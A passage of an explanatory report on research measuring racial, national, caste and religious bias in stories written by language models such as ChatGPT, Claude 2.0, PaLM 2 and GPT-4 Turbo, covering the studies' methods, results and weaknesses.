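The prompts describe 50 situations: 15 at school, 15 at work and 20 among friends, siblings or romantic partners. Each situation has two versions. In the neutral version, nobody depends on anyone else. For example, a student excels in science class, a doctor works an overtime shift, or a couple goes on a date. In the other version, one character depends on another, as when a star student mentors a struggling one, a doctor treats a patient, or one partner pays the other's bill. The character who helps, pays or decides has the stronger role, and the other has the weaker role.

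The "weaker" roles include a client who needs a social worker and a customer caught stealing by a cashier, but also a rookie mentored by a professional athlete and a customer who buys insurance. Since roles like buying insurance aren't humiliating, a group can have a high share of the weaker roles without every one of those stories being demeaning.

The prompts leave race, gender and sexual orientation open, but all of them contain the word "American", which turns out to matter.

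### From a first name to a race

The researchers trained a version of ChatGPT 3.5 to pick out each character's name, pronouns and titles, because 500,000 stories were too many to read by hand. On 4,600 stories they had labelled themselves, 98.1% of the names it returned were correct, and it found 99.3% of the names in the text. Gender references were harder to identify. The model found only about 80% of them before the extra training, partly because it confused "they" for one person with "they" for a group, and 97% afterwards.

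Going from a name to a race involves much more guesswork. About 91% of the responses used first names only, and the US Census releases data only on surnames. The researchers turned to Florida's voter records, in which 27.4 million people state their own race. For each first name, they calculated the share of its bearers who chose each race:

ℓ(race, name) = people with that name who chose that race ÷ all people with that name

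Each character then counts in fractions. In these records 86.9% of the people named Juan are Hispanic or Latino, so a character named Juan adds 0.869 to the Latino count, and the remainder goes to other groups. John adds 0.88 to the White count. A group's share of the characters, p, is the average of its fractions over all n characters:

p(race) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(race, name of each character)

The alternative would be to assign each name wholly to the most common race among its bearers. A name whose bearers are 60% White would then count as entirely White, and the statistics would leave out the other 40%.

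Florida's records have no category for Middle Eastern and North African people, and they combine Pacific Islanders with Asians. For these two groups the researchers used a dataset of 706,165 living people with Wikipedia pages, sorted by country. In this study, a name therefore counts as "Middle Eastern or North African" if it is common among notable people from countries such as Egypt, Iran, Israel and Turkey.

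Some names end up in groups that few readers would guess. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues list each model's most common names in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, a fuller account of the same study. Pierre counts as 67.9% Black, Akira as 61.5% and Rohan as 60.5%. The figure for Pierre is probably due to Florida's large Haitian community. Pierre was ChatGPT 4's second most common "Black" name, after Jamal. The model used it 48 times, always in the weaker role, but many of these characters may have been French.

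The opposite mistake is harder to see. If a model wrote about a Black woman named Sarah, the method would count her as 83% White. In a story of under 100 words, a reader might have no clue to her race except her name. The counts are best understood as a measure of what the names signal, which is how the researchers describe them.

### Who appears when nobody needs help

To measure omission, the researchers took only the neutral stories and calculated a representation ratio:

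representation ratio = group's share of the characters ÷ group's share of the reference population

A ratio of 1 means that the two shares match. In workplace stories, about 79% of the median model's characters were White, compared with 58.9% of the US population, a ratio of 1.34 (79 ÷ 58.9). Middle Eastern and North African characters had the lowest ratio, about 0.22. They made up about 0.8% of the characters, against a reference share of 3.8%. The shares of characters in this table are the published ratios multiplied by the reference shares.

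| Group | Reference share | Share of workplace characters (median model) | Median ratio | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.9% | 79% | 1.34 | 1.28–1.38 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.66 | 0.52–0.94 |
| Black | 13.6% | 7.6% | 0.56 | 0.42–0.71 |
| Latino | 19.1% | 7.8% | 0.41 | 0.37–0.50 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.29 | 0.27–0.34 |
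| Asian | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.25 | 0.21–0.28 |
| Middle Eastern or North African | 3.8% | 0.8% | 0.22 | 0.15–0.32 |

The results differ little across the five models, although four companies built them. School and relationship stories gave similar results, with White ratios of about 1.2 to 1.4. In the romance stories, couples other than a man and a woman were also scarce, at less than 3% of the total.

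Part of the White surplus comes from the method. Florida's voters are 63.9% White, so a random sample of them would score 63.9 ÷ 58.9 = 1.08. Most of the surplus remains unexplained, and a more likely cause is that the models keep reusing a few names. Across the whole collection, about a quarter of the 612,181 named characters are called Sarah or John. The models used fewer than 3,000 different first names, whereas Florida's voters have over 447,000.

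The ratio of 0.22 is less reliable than the others because its reference share of 3.8% comes from the Wikipedia dataset, which covers notable people from all over the world. The census had no Middle Eastern and North African category in 2022. With a reference share of 1%, the ratio for the same stories would have been about 0.8.

The ratio of 0.66 for Pacific Islanders, or two-thirds of the expected number, makes their representation look better than it was. The models produced almost no name with more than a 24% likelihood of being Pacific Islander, and the score comes from adding up the tiny likelihoods attached to ordinary names. For Native Americans and Alaska Natives, almost no name had a likelihood above 10%. That result is ambiguous because many Native Americans have the same first names as their neighbours. A Navajo woman named Sarah would count as mostly White whether a person or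 a model invented her.

Searching the stories for words avoids this problem. The researchers looked for the names of peoples and places in all 500,000 stories. "Native Hawaiian", "Pacific Islander" and "Samoa" never described a character. "Native American" appeared in 109 stories, "Inuit" in 13, "Navajo" in 8 and "Cherokee" in 7. In 68 of the 109 stories, Native Americans were only a topic in a history lesson. In 18 of the 19 cases where a Native American character had the stronger role, the character was teaching a traditional craft such as making dreamcatchers.

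Twelve of the 13 Inuit characters were sick patients. In the remaining story, an American named Sarah travels to a remote Alaskan village and teaches her Inuit friend to ice fish.

### Who gets the weaker role

The name Maria appeared far more often when a story included someone who needed help. In the neutral school stories, Maria appeared 550 times and Sarah 11,699 times. In stories where a star student mentored a struggling one, Maria was the struggling student 13,580 times, more than twice as often as Sarah.

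Shieh and colleagues measure this with the subordination ratio:

subordination ratio = group's share of the weaker roles ÷ group's share of the stronger roles

A ratio above 1 means the group appears more often in the weaker role. The researchers also calculate this ratio for individual names. For example, the five models wrote 75,000 school stories with a star student and a struggling one. The struggling student was named Juan in 2,213 stories (2.95%) and the star was named Juan in 12 (0.016%), so the name's ratio is about 184.

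A ratio this large depends on its small denominator. If the models had written 24 stories with Juan as the star instead of 12, the ratio would have fallen to 92, though readers would hardly have noticed the difference. Across school, work and relationships, PaLM 2 wrote 126 of the 127 stories in which Juan had the stronger role. Claude 2.0 wrote the other one, along with 1,380 in which he had the weaker role. When a name never appeared in one of the roles, the researchers had to add a small artificial count to calculate the ratio.

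Single names can also be misleading because models tend to reuse a name in the same kind of role, as with the lighthouse keepers named Elias. Claude 2.0 gave James, a mostly White name, the weaker role nearly six times as often as the stronger one. PaLM 2 did much the same with Mary. It also cast a student called Amari, a name that is 86.4% Black, as the star 1,251 times. That one name is probably why Black girls appear to do better than White girls in PaLM 2's school stories.

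The pattern holds for many names, so a habit involving a single name can't explain it. All nine of Claude 2.0's most common Latino names appeared more often in the weaker role, usually by a wide margin: Diego 726 times to 0, Luis 568 to 4, Ana 97 to 4. Of its nine most common White names, five appeared more often in the stronger role and four in the weaker.

### Separating race from gender

The models also tended to make girls the star students and boys the struggling ones, so part of Juan's ratio comes from his being a boy. The next table shows the subordination ratios for male students, counting every name by its fractions. The last column is the Latino ratio divided by the White ratio, which shows how much worse Latino boys did than White boys in the same model's stories.

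| Model | Latino boys | White boys | Latino ÷ White |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 9.6 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Claude 2.0 | 19.2 | 1.4 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2 | 5.3 | 19.2 | 0.3 |
| PaLM 2 | 7.4 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

White boys struggled in every model's stories. Latino boys did only slightly worse than White boys in ChatGPT 3.5's stories, but far worse in Claude 2.0's. Llama 2 seems to reverse the pattern, but it hardly ever made any boy the star. The difference in its stories appears among girls, with a ratio of 2.8 for Latina students and 0.57 for White students.

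These figures understate the role of distinctive names. Each character named John or Jake adds a small fraction to the Latino count, and there are so many of these characters that the fractions pull the Latino ratio towards the White one. Shieh and colleagues therefore designed another measure, the median racialized subordination ratio. They compare characters of one gender at a time, counting only names whose likelihood of belonging to a group exceeds a threshold. They repeat the calculation for every threshold from 1% to 100% and take the median of the results.

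By this measure, Asian, Black, Latino and Middle Eastern characters appeared more often in the weaker role in 104 of 120 combinations of model, setting, race and gender. White characters did so in one of 30. The same measure produced the widely quoted figure that Latino boys in Claude 2.0's stories were 1,308.6 times more likely to struggle than to excel. That ratio is so high because Claude 2.0 wrote almost no star students with distinctively Latino names, so the 104 combinations are better evidence.

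The ratio also varied by setting. In the median model, it was 0.45 for Asian women at school, where they more often had the stronger role, but 3.75 at work. Priya is an extreme example. She had the weaker role in 490 workplace stories and never had the stronger role or appeared in a neutral story. Most often, she was a new employee mentored by a software developer. The high proportion of software developers in the United States who are Asian, 36.4% according to the labour statistics that the researchers cite, does not justify this pattern, because if the stories reflected that workforce, many of the mentors would also be Asian.

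### The perpetual foreigner

Characters with certain names seem to need help because the stories make them newcomers to the country. In one Claude 2.0 story, John, the star of his Spanish class, notices that Maria, who has just moved from Mexico, is struggling, and he tutors her in Spanish, her native language. In a ChatGPT 4 story, Charlie helps Ahmed, a "cantankerous" engineering student from Cairo who struggles with English. Elsewhere, Ahmed has fled a war-torn country. In a PaLM 2 story, Priya has come from India and needs John's help adjusting to American work culture.

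Shieh and colleagues identify this as the "perpetual foreigner" stereotype, the idea that members of certain groups are newcomers even if their families have lived in the country for generations. Any one of these stories could be true, since many students do come from Mexico or Egypt. Across many stories, though, a name like Ahmed leads the models to add a foreign birthplace, which then explains the character's difficulties.

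Black characters are more often local people in trouble. In a Claude 2.0 story, Jamal has lost his job and cannot feed his three children. A social worker named Sara arranges food deliveries, stops the power company from cutting him off, and tells him that helping people is her calling. The story does not include anything Jamal did for himself. The researchers see this as the "white savior" stereotype, in which a person of colour exists mainly to show how good the helper is.

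It isn't clear how common these plots are, because the researchers did not estimate what percentage of all stories about characters named Maria or Ahmed fit the pattern. They chose the published examples from the largest clusters of similar stories. Two of the researchers checked their definitions of the stereotypes on 24 stories, agreed on 75% of them at first and settled the rest by discussion.

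### The word "American" in the prompt

The prompts may have encouraged the models to write about foreigners. When a story has a stronger and a weaker character, the prompt calls only the stronger one American, as in "an American star student who mentors a struggling student". People seldom mention that a character is American unless it makes a difference, so a model might reasonably infer that the other character comes from somewhere else. If so, the wording partly explains why Maria arrives from Mexico.

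Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues investigated this in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (2026). They first searched the original study's 500,000 stories again, looking for nationality instead of race. Two members of the team had worked on that study.

Searching for country and nationality words can miscount characters, because "Mexican" may describe a restaurant and "Jordan" may be a basketball player. In a test on 611 examples, only 59% of the nationalities that a simple search assigned to the weaker character were correct. A version of GPT-4.1 Mini trained to match nationalities to characters raised the figure to 98%.

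Foreign characters were almost absent from the neutral stories. Of the 250,000 stories, 11,830 mentioned a foreign country or nationality, usually as a cuisine, a language or a holiday destination. Only 210, or 0.08% of the neutral stories, used it to describe a character, whereas 14.3% of people in the United States were born abroad. (Nguyen and colleagues give 1.8%, which is 210 as a share of the 11,830.) The comparison with the population is loose because a writer often has no reason to mention where someone was born.

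Of the stories with a stronger and a weaker role, 9,050 had a character with a foreign nationality or ancestry. This was the weaker character in 8,919 stories and the stronger character in 145, and both totals include 14 stories in which it was both. The study's headline result, that foreign characters were 61.5 times as likely to have the weaker role as the stronger one, is 8,919 divided by 145. Italy accounted for 42% of the foreign references in stronger roles, and all but two of those stories had a person of Italian descent teaching someone to cook Italian food. No character with the stronger role came from an African country or had a named African ancestry.

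The ratio of 61.5 is weak evidence of bias, however, because the prompt had already made the stronger character American. That character could be foreign only by ancestry, such as through an Italian grandmother, while the weaker character could come from anywhere. Even an unbiased writer would produce a lopsided ratio under those rules. A fairer test, which neither study ran, would make the weaker character American instead, for example by asking for a story in which a star student mentors a struggling American student, or would leave out nationality.

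### Which countries get which roles

The stronger character was American in every case, so the label can't explain why different nationalities get different weaker roles. Mexico accounted for 18.4% of the foreign nationalities in weaker roles, France for 12.4% and India for 12.2%. France's share shows that weaker roles don't go only to people from poorer countries. But the French characters tended to be friends or romantic partners, while the Indian characters tended to be new employees learning from a software developer.

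For every country with more than 15 mentions, Nguyen and colleagues counted how often its people appeared in each of the 150 possible roles: 50 neutral, 50 stronger and 50 weaker. They then grouped countries whose people appeared in similar roles in similar proportions. The grouping software had no information about where the countries were or what happened in the stories.

The researchers measured variety within a group using entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of characters in each role. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally common roles that would produce the same variety, which is easier to interpret and can be at most 150.

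| Countries | Most common role | Share of characters in that role | Variety, in equally common roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | New employee whom a software developer mentors | 59.3% | 7 |
| Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Peru, Syria | Patient whom a doctor treats | 57.5% | 7 |
| Afghanistan, Iraq, Philippines, Vietnam | Patient whom a nurse treats | 50.5% | 8 |
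| Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, Cuba, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom | Friend who learns a life skill | 19.5% | 19 |
| China, Ecuador, Mexico, Romania, South Korea, Thailand, Venezuela | Struggling student in a foreign language class | 17.7% | 25 |

The strongest result from the old stories is that characters' roles varied with their nationality. Nigerian and Guatemalan characters were most likely to be patients. French and Brazilian characters were likely to be somebody's friend, and about three-quarters of the stories in their group concerned friends, siblings or partners. Wealth explains only part of the pattern, since Russia is grouped with India, and Colombia with Sweden. Mexican and Chinese characters had the most varied roles, though over a quarter of the characters in their group were struggling in a foreign language or English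 class.

The hospital stories also show how the word "American" can shape a plot. The prompt asked for an American doctor treating a patient in need and didn't mention travel. In one response, ChatGPT 4 sent a cardiologist to a makeshift clinic in rural Guatemala, where she saves a girl with equipment she brought from home. In another, an American nurse in Afghanistan treats a child with shrapnel in his chest. If the word "American" leads a model to set the story abroad, many of the patients will be foreign. But the use of Guatemala or Afghanistan rather than France must still come from the model's training.

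### Stronger characters from 195 countries

Nguyen and colleagues then ran new prompts that varied the stronger character's country. In the 50 situations with a stronger and a weaker role, they replaced "American" with "from" and the name of a country, for example a star student from Iran or a software developer from Canada. They did this for 195 countries, including the United States, and collected 30 stories for each combination of situation and country, 292,500 in all. All came from GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, because many of the original models were no longer available.

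A star student from Iran hardly ever mentored a struggling foreigner, whereas the American often did, so the models were not simply favouring whichever country the prompt named. A second country came up in 17,336 stories, but it was used to describe a character in only 172, always the one in the weaker role.

Of those 172 stories, 21 came from the prompts about the United States, and no other country had more than six. The rate was 1.4% for the United States (21 in 1,500) and 0.05% for the other 194 countries together (151 in 291,000). A foreigner was about 27 times as likely to appear in the weaker role when the stronger character was American. Immigration doesn't explain the gap, because Canada and Australia have proportionally more immigrants.

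Naming a nationality is therefore not enough to make the other character foreign. The result suggests that models associate Americans in particular with helping foreigners. But it only partly answers the objection about the original prompts, because it doesn't show how often models would write such stories if the prompt left out nationality, as most people's requests probably do.

GPT-4.1 Nano also seems to have written these stories less often than the 2023 models, at a rate of 1.4% compared with 3.6%. Nguyen and colleagues treat the rates as similar because they put the older models' rate at 1.8%. They divided the 8,919 weaker foreign characters by all 500,000 stories, but only 250,000 of those stories had a weaker role. The difference may be due to changes in training, or to "from the United States" suggesting a contrast less strongly than "American" does. It doesn't affect the comparison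 between countries, which uses a single model throughout.

Both searches miss some foreign characters because they look for the names of countries and nationalities. An engineer from Cairo, for example, counts only if the story also mentions Egypt. The researchers also did not repeat the count of first names on the new stories, so it is unknown whether GPT-4.1 Nano still makes Juan the struggling student when the star comes from the United States.

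Stories that put people from other countries in the stronger role still differed depending on the country. Nguyen and colleagues divided them by whether the country belongs to the Group of 77, a bloc of mostly poorer countries, and looked for the phrases that best separated the two sets. Stories about the bloc's members mentioned mango trees, bustling markets and sparkling eyes more often. In one of them, an insurance agent in Kabul has to explain a product that is "a foreign concept to many". Stories about countries outside the bloc mentioned final exams, clear explanations and coffee breaks more often. The prompts were otherwise identical, so the country must have made the difference. The size of the difference is harder to judge, because any two large collections of text have some phrases that separate them, and the researchers do not report how many stories contained these.

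All of these prompts were in English, and none dealt with religion. Sorting characters by nationality also treats each country as a single group, which would hide differences of caste and religion in India.

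## Counting caste and religion in stories set in India

In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) counted how often each caste and religion appeared in 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in India, written by GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. High-caste Hindu families made up a far larger share of the stories than of the population. Asking for more variety changed the mix of castes, sometimes too much, but added few Muslims in any of the four states studied.

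Caste is a hereditary ranking of families, historically tied to occupation. It began in Hinduism, though many Indians of other religions also have a caste. India's government sorts over 3,000 castes and subcastes into four categories for its affirmative action programmes. The Scheduled Castes include people once treated as "untouchable", many of whom call themselves Dalits. The Scheduled Tribes are indigenous peoples outside the caste system. Other Backward Classes (OBC) are middle-ranking castes that the government considers disadvantaged. The remaining castes, including the Brahmins at the top of the traditional order, are General Castes.

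### Prompts and coding

Each prompt asked for a 500-word story about a birth ritual, a wedding or a death ritual in one of four states: Uttar Pradesh in the north, Tamil Nadu in the south, Odisha in the east and Rajasthan in the west. Half of the prompts didn't mention caste, and the researchers used those stories to count religions. The other half asked the model to mention the main participants' caste "if and where relevant", and the researchers used those stories to count castes.

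The researchers sent each prompt in three forms. The plain form started a new conversation every time. The other two included the stories the model had already written and asked for either "another" one or "a different" one. The researchers collected 100 stories for each of the 72 combinations, or 7,200 in total. They chose not to ask explicitly for another caste or religion, because the model would simply have followed the instruction.

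The caste counts therefore show which castes GPT-4 Turbo named when a user had already raised the subject, not how it responds to fully open prompts. Someone who just asks for a wedding story may never see a caste mentioned.

The researchers read and coded all the stories by hand, so they didn't have to guess identities from first names. They looked up each caste in government lists. For example, they counted a story about a family of Dhobis, or washermen, in Uttar Pradesh as Scheduled Caste. Another story described the "Dashkumar" caste mourning an elder, but the researchers found no such caste in the lists or on the web, so they recorded it as invented. For religion, they relied on details such as a mosque or *prasad*, the food that Hindus share after temple prayers. About 8.5% of the stories had too few of these details to classify, and the researchers generally left them out.

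### Which castes appeared

In birth stories written from the plain prompt, General Castes were overrepresented relative to their share of the population in every state, by 54 percentage points in Uttar Pradesh and 34 in Odisha. The table gives their share of each set of stories under the plain prompt, then the request for "another" story, then the request for "a different" one.

| State | General Castes in population | Birth stories | Death stories | Wedding stories |
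|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 27% | 70 / 16 / 27% | 78 / 7 / 12% | 78 / 23 / 24% |
| Odisha | 15% | 50 / 11 / 27% | 39 / 9 / 3% | 51 / 15 / 18% |
| Tamil Nadu | 5% | 52 / 12 / 27% | 28 / 12 / 16% | 54 / 29 / 30% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 20% | 76 / 73 / 65% | 77 / 23 / 23% | 84 / 39 / 42% |

The plain stories also portrayed these families as more prestigious. In the death stories, words such as "respected" and "revered" were more common under the plain prompt than under the other two. The plain wedding stories emphasized luxury and grandeur.

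Both requests for variety lowered the General Castes' share in all 12 combinations of state and ritual, but the size of the drop varied widely. In Rajasthan's death stories the share fell from 78% to 7%, well below the 27% in the population. In Uttar Pradesh's birth stories it hardly changed. The more pointed request, for "a different" story, was no more effective than the request for "another", and it left General Castes with a larger share in nine of the 12 combinations.

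OBC families often replaced them. Scheduled Castes make up 20% of Uttar Pradesh's population, but they appeared in only 4% of its plain birth stories, 5% of the "another" stories and 9% of the "different" ones.

Some of the erratic results may come from the way the stories were produced. Each plain story was generated independently, but the model wrote the others with its earlier stories in the context. If an early story featured one community, the model could keep returning to that community or avoid it for the rest of the set. A hundred such stories therefore can't be treated as a hundred separate observations, and a second set might have given different results.

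### Religion hardly changed

Outside Odisha, at least 98% of the plain stories in every set were Hindu. Requests for variety made little difference, and the Hindu share never fell below 91%. Muslims are 19% of Uttar Pradesh's population but accounted for an average of about 1.3% of its stories across the nine sets, a representation ratio of 0.07. Prompts for "a different" story about the state produced no Muslim families for any of the three rituals.

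Seth and colleagues' method of asking for variety usually works. *NoveltyBench* (2025), a test of how varied models' answers are, found that asking for a different answer while the model could see its earlier ones worked better than rewording the prompt or telling the model to be original. With this method, three models became roughly as varied as human writers. But a story can differ from the last one in its names, village and ceremony and still be about a Hindu family, so a general measure of variety can improve while a religious minority remains absent.

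GPT-4 Turbo probably had enough text about Indian Muslims to write about them, since Wikipedia and other common sources contain plenty. The researchers conjecture that the model writes nearly all its stories about whichever group appears most often in its training text.

Odisha is the exception. In its death stories, the share of religions other than Hinduism and Islam rose from 17% under the plain prompt to 54% and then 97%. Most of these stories described tribal rituals. The census puts only 4% of Odisha's people in that category, but the gap is partly due to differences in how the census and the researchers classify tribal families. Scheduled Tribes make up 22% of the state's people, while Muslims and followers of other religions together make up only 6%. Even if all of that 6% were tribal, the census must record most of Odisha's tribal people as Hindu.

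These tribal stories show why a higher count isn't always an improvement. They generally described the community as "tribal" without naming a tribe, and they tended to present death as a natural event that people celebrate with music and dance. A reader wouldn't learn which tribes live in Odisha or how their funerals differ.

The stories about Odisha also had the most fabrication. Invented castes accounted for 18.2% of the caste names in them, compared with 4.9% for Tamil Nadu, 2.8% for Rajasthan and 2.4% for Uttar Pradesh. The model made up rituals in 96 of the 1,800 Odisha stories.

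### A test with marriages between castes

Marriages between castes are rare in India. Goli, Singh and Sekher, in *Exploring the Myth of Mixed Marriages in India*, used a 2005 survey that asked women whether their husband's family was of the same caste as their own. About 5% of the women nationally, and 2% in Rajasthan, said it was not. Such marriages were far more common in GPT-4 Turbo's wedding stories. This surprised Seth and colleagues, who suggested that the model might be choosing the bride's and groom's castes separately.

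That idea can be tested with a simple formula. If a group's share of the population is p, the chance that the bride belongs to it and the groom doesn't is p × (1 − p). Adding this up over all the groups gives the expected rate of mixed marriages:

expected rate = Σ p(1 − p)

Scheduled Tribes are outside the caste system, so the researchers left them out. In Rajasthan that leaves General Castes at 27%, OBC at 42% and Scheduled Castes at 18%. Dividing each by their total of 87% gives shares of 0.31, 0.48 and 0.21. The expected rate is 0.31 × 0.69 + 0.48 × 0.52 + 0.21 × 0.79 = 0.63, or 63%. The stories reached 53% when the prompt asked for "another" and 59% when it asked for "a different" one, but only 16% with the plain prompt.

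The plain stories are consistent with the explanation if the formula uses each caste's share in the stories instead of its share of the population. A model that picks castes at random can still pick some more often than others, in proportions that differ from the population's. In Rajasthan's plain wedding stories, the shares were 78% General, 9% OBC and no Scheduled Castes. With so many people from one group, few couples would be mixed, and the formula gives 19%, close to the actual 16%.

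The table repeats this for all four states. The number outside the brackets is the rate in the stories, and the number inside is the rate expected if the model had paired the castes in that set at random.

| State | Actual marriages | Plain | "Another" | "A different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 2% | 16% (19%) | 53% (50%) | 59% (56%) |
| Odisha | 14% | 45% (53%) | 59% (52%) | 54% (54%) |
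| Tamil Nadu | 3% | 39% (51%) | 58% (52%) | 48% (45%) |
| Uttar Pradesh | 9% | 18% (25%) | 68% (58%) | 65% (62%) |

It matters whether a couple's castes match because Indian families usually arrange marriages within their caste, and some react violently when someone marries outside it. A writer who knew this would seldom pair a Brahmin bride with a Dalit groom without making the difference in caste the subject of the story. If the stories mix castes about as often as random pairing would, the model probably assigns each spouse's caste mostly independently of the other's.

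Another possible reason for the high rates is that love across caste lines makes a good plot. Words such as "acceptance" and "barriers" were typical of the stories that followed a request for variety. Under the "another" prompt, mixed couples were 3 to 10 points more common than chance in every state, so some of these couples may have been mixed for the sake of the plot. In the plain stories, mixed couples were 3 to 12 points less common than chance in every state, which suggests a slight tendency to pair characters from the same group. This tendency is much weaker than in actual families.

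The actual rates in the table are less certain than they look. Seth and colleagues took them from a paper by Das and colleagues that inferred spouses' castes indirectly from a survey of 2005–06. Scroll.in, an Indian news site, reports that paper's figure for Hindus in Uttar Pradesh as 3.6%, not 9%. Both figures are well below the rate in every set of stories.

### The population figures

Seth and colleagues credit their population shares to India's 2011 census. The share for OBC families can't have come from there, because that census had separate counts only for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. The real source may be the Socio Economic and Caste Census, another exercise from the same period, which is also in their references.

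The problem affects the headline numbers because the General Castes are everyone outside the other three categories. An error in the OBC share therefore shifts the General share by the same amount in the opposite direction. In Tamil Nadu, for instance, lowering the OBC share from 70% to 60% would raise the General share from 5% to 15%. The figures for Uttar Pradesh add up to only 91%. If all of the missing 9% were General Castes, their excess in the plain birth stories would fall from 54 percentage points to 45, which is still very large.

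The comparison for Scheduled Castes avoids this difficulty because the census counted them. They average about 20% of the population across the four states but 6.5% of the plain stories, a representation ratio of about 0.33. They are underrepresented in 11 of the 12 plain sets; the exception is death stories in Odisha.

Better figures are coming. The census now in progress includes a question on caste for every household, for the first time since independence, according to Hindustan Times' *Caste among 40 questions notified for the second phase of the Census* (2026). There are no results yet. Residents of Uttar Pradesh and three other states could begin filling in their forms online on 16 November 2026, as Webindia123's *Census 2027* (2026) reports, and the door-to-door count starts on 25 January. The results may still be disputed. In *Is Caste Census Only In Name?*, Bhardwaj (2026) describes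 opposition politicians asking how officials will record answers without a prepared list of castes for each state.

### Significance tests and the choice of rituals

Seth and colleagues mark dozens of differences as statistically significant without correcting for the number of tests, arguing that no correction was necessary because they compared each set of stories with the census only once. But the caste charts alone contain 144 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about seven would look significant by chance even if the model were unbiased. The small differences are therefore unreliable, though chance is not a plausible explanation for the large ones. With 100 independent stories and a true share of 20%, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100), or 4 points, and the excess in Uttar Pradesh is about 13 times that.

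The results may not extend beyond rituals. The researchers chose births, weddings and deaths because caste and religion are visible enough in them to code. The word "ritual" may also have steered the model towards Hindu ceremonies. A story about a bus journey or a cricket match might show a different mix of castes and religions, or no identifiable caste. All the prompts were in English. All six researchers belong to General Castes, which they acknowledge could have influenced their reading of the stories.

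Zaveri and Shah (2025), in *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, found a similar shortage using prompts that didn't mention rituals or caste. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 50 hypothetical names of people in each of 128 occupational groups in India, and inferred caste from the surnames. In each of nine broad divisions of work, Scheduled Caste names made up at most 4% of the total and Scheduled Tribe names at most 1%, although these groups make up 17.9% and 15.8% of India's workers.

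Part of that gap arises because Zaveri and Shah assigned each surname entirely to its most likely category, which undercounts smaller groups. Even with this method, the Scheduled Caste share rose to between 10% and 13% when the prompt named a district. When the prompt asked for names from all the caste categories, the share rose again, but the added names clustered in jobs that need less schooling. Representation improved but brought a stereotype with it, much as in Odisha's tribal stories.

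### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the story count on a model from 2025 or 2026. Newer research has tested for stereotypes instead. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with about 45,000 prompts in English. It measured the share of answers that followed a stereotype, where 0.5 means no preference. The share was 0.727 for caste and 0.581 for religion, but the margin of error for religion includes 0.5.

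Religion showed the more persistent bias in the 2023 stories but scored best of the nine kinds of bias in the 2026 test. These results are compatible because a model can avoid insulting Muslims and still leave them out, and a test that names a religion in every question can't detect omission.

On fill-in-the-blank questions about caste, the models declined to answer 8.7% of those with a negative description, such as "polluted", but only 1.0% of those with a positive one, such as "pure". When they did answer, they nearly always chose the caste that fit the stereotype. Training that produces this pattern of refusals could stop a model from writing a demeaning story about a Dalit family without making it any less likely to choose a Brahmin family for a respectable one.

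*How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) found a similar pattern in tests of GPT-5. A narrow set of upper-caste surnames, such as Sharma and Iyer, dominated the roles of engineer, professor and laboratory head, while Dalit names tended to be associated with dirt, danger or an inspiring struggle.

Newer models also moderately favour some regions of India. *Common to Whom?* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2, Gemini and Qwen on multiple-choice questions about Indian customs that named no region. With five regions to choose from, an unbiased model would pick each about 20% of the time. The models picked Central India's customs 25% to 29% of the time, and most picked West India's 13% to 18% of the time. A user who asks for "an Indian wedding" without naming a state may therefore get one that is somewhat more northern than a random choice would be.

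## Changing only the nationality in the prompt: what varies and what stays the same

When researchers change only the nationality in a request for a story, models change the names, food and scenery but keep much of the rest the same. Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, compared stories for 193 nationalities and found that 9% to 17% of the vocabulary, depending on the model, accounted for the differences. The words that change follow patterns, such as deserts for Egypt and more hardship for poorer countries. The evidence that models also reuse the same plot is weaker because it comes mostly from close reading of stories by one small model.

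### One request, many nationalities

Researchers write one request, change only the identity word and compare the stories. Because a model draws its words at random, they collect several stories for each version and check whether stories differ more between nationalities than within one. The identity word must account for any such extra difference, since nothing else in the prompt changed. Nguyen and colleagues used the same logic when they replaced the American cue in role stories with other countries. Like other tests that name a group, this one can't detect whether a model leaves the group out when the prompt doesn't name it.

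*The African Woman is Rhythmic and Soulful* (2024), an early and informal example, compared stories about "Rebecca" with stories about "a young Chinese girl" and found that the stories about the Chinese girl tended to have exotic, stereotyped settings.

Bhatt and colleagues asked how deep such changes go, distinguishing templated localization, which changes the cultural markers but keeps the plot, from holistic localization, in which the culture also shapes the plot, setting and values. They illustrate the difference with a story about honesty. In the templated version, a boy gets too much change at a shop and returns it, after baseball practice if he is Mark in Chicago and after cricket practice if he is Biren in Bangalore. In the holistic version, Mark returns the money at a bagel shop in Pittsburgh, while Biren is a tired driver in Mumbai who turns round because a passenger has left a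 bag in his auto-rickshaw.

To see which of these the models do, the researchers used prompts such as "Write a children's story about honesty for an Indian kid in English." They combined 193 nationalities, as a stand-in for cultures, with 125 topics. Of the topics, 35 came from earlier work and 90 from surveys and theories of how values differ between societies. For example, a World Values Survey question about corruption became the topic "corruption". Choosing such topics gave the models ample opportunity to vary the plot, since cultures are known to disagree on them.

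The researchers collected five stories per prompt, or 120,625 from each of five models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and Google's Gemma 3 12B.

### Finding the cultural markers

The method first scores how strongly each word is associated with each nationality. The score is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which in its standard form is:

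NPMI(w, c) = ln( p(w, c) ÷ (p(w) × p(c)) ) ÷ (−ln p(w, c))

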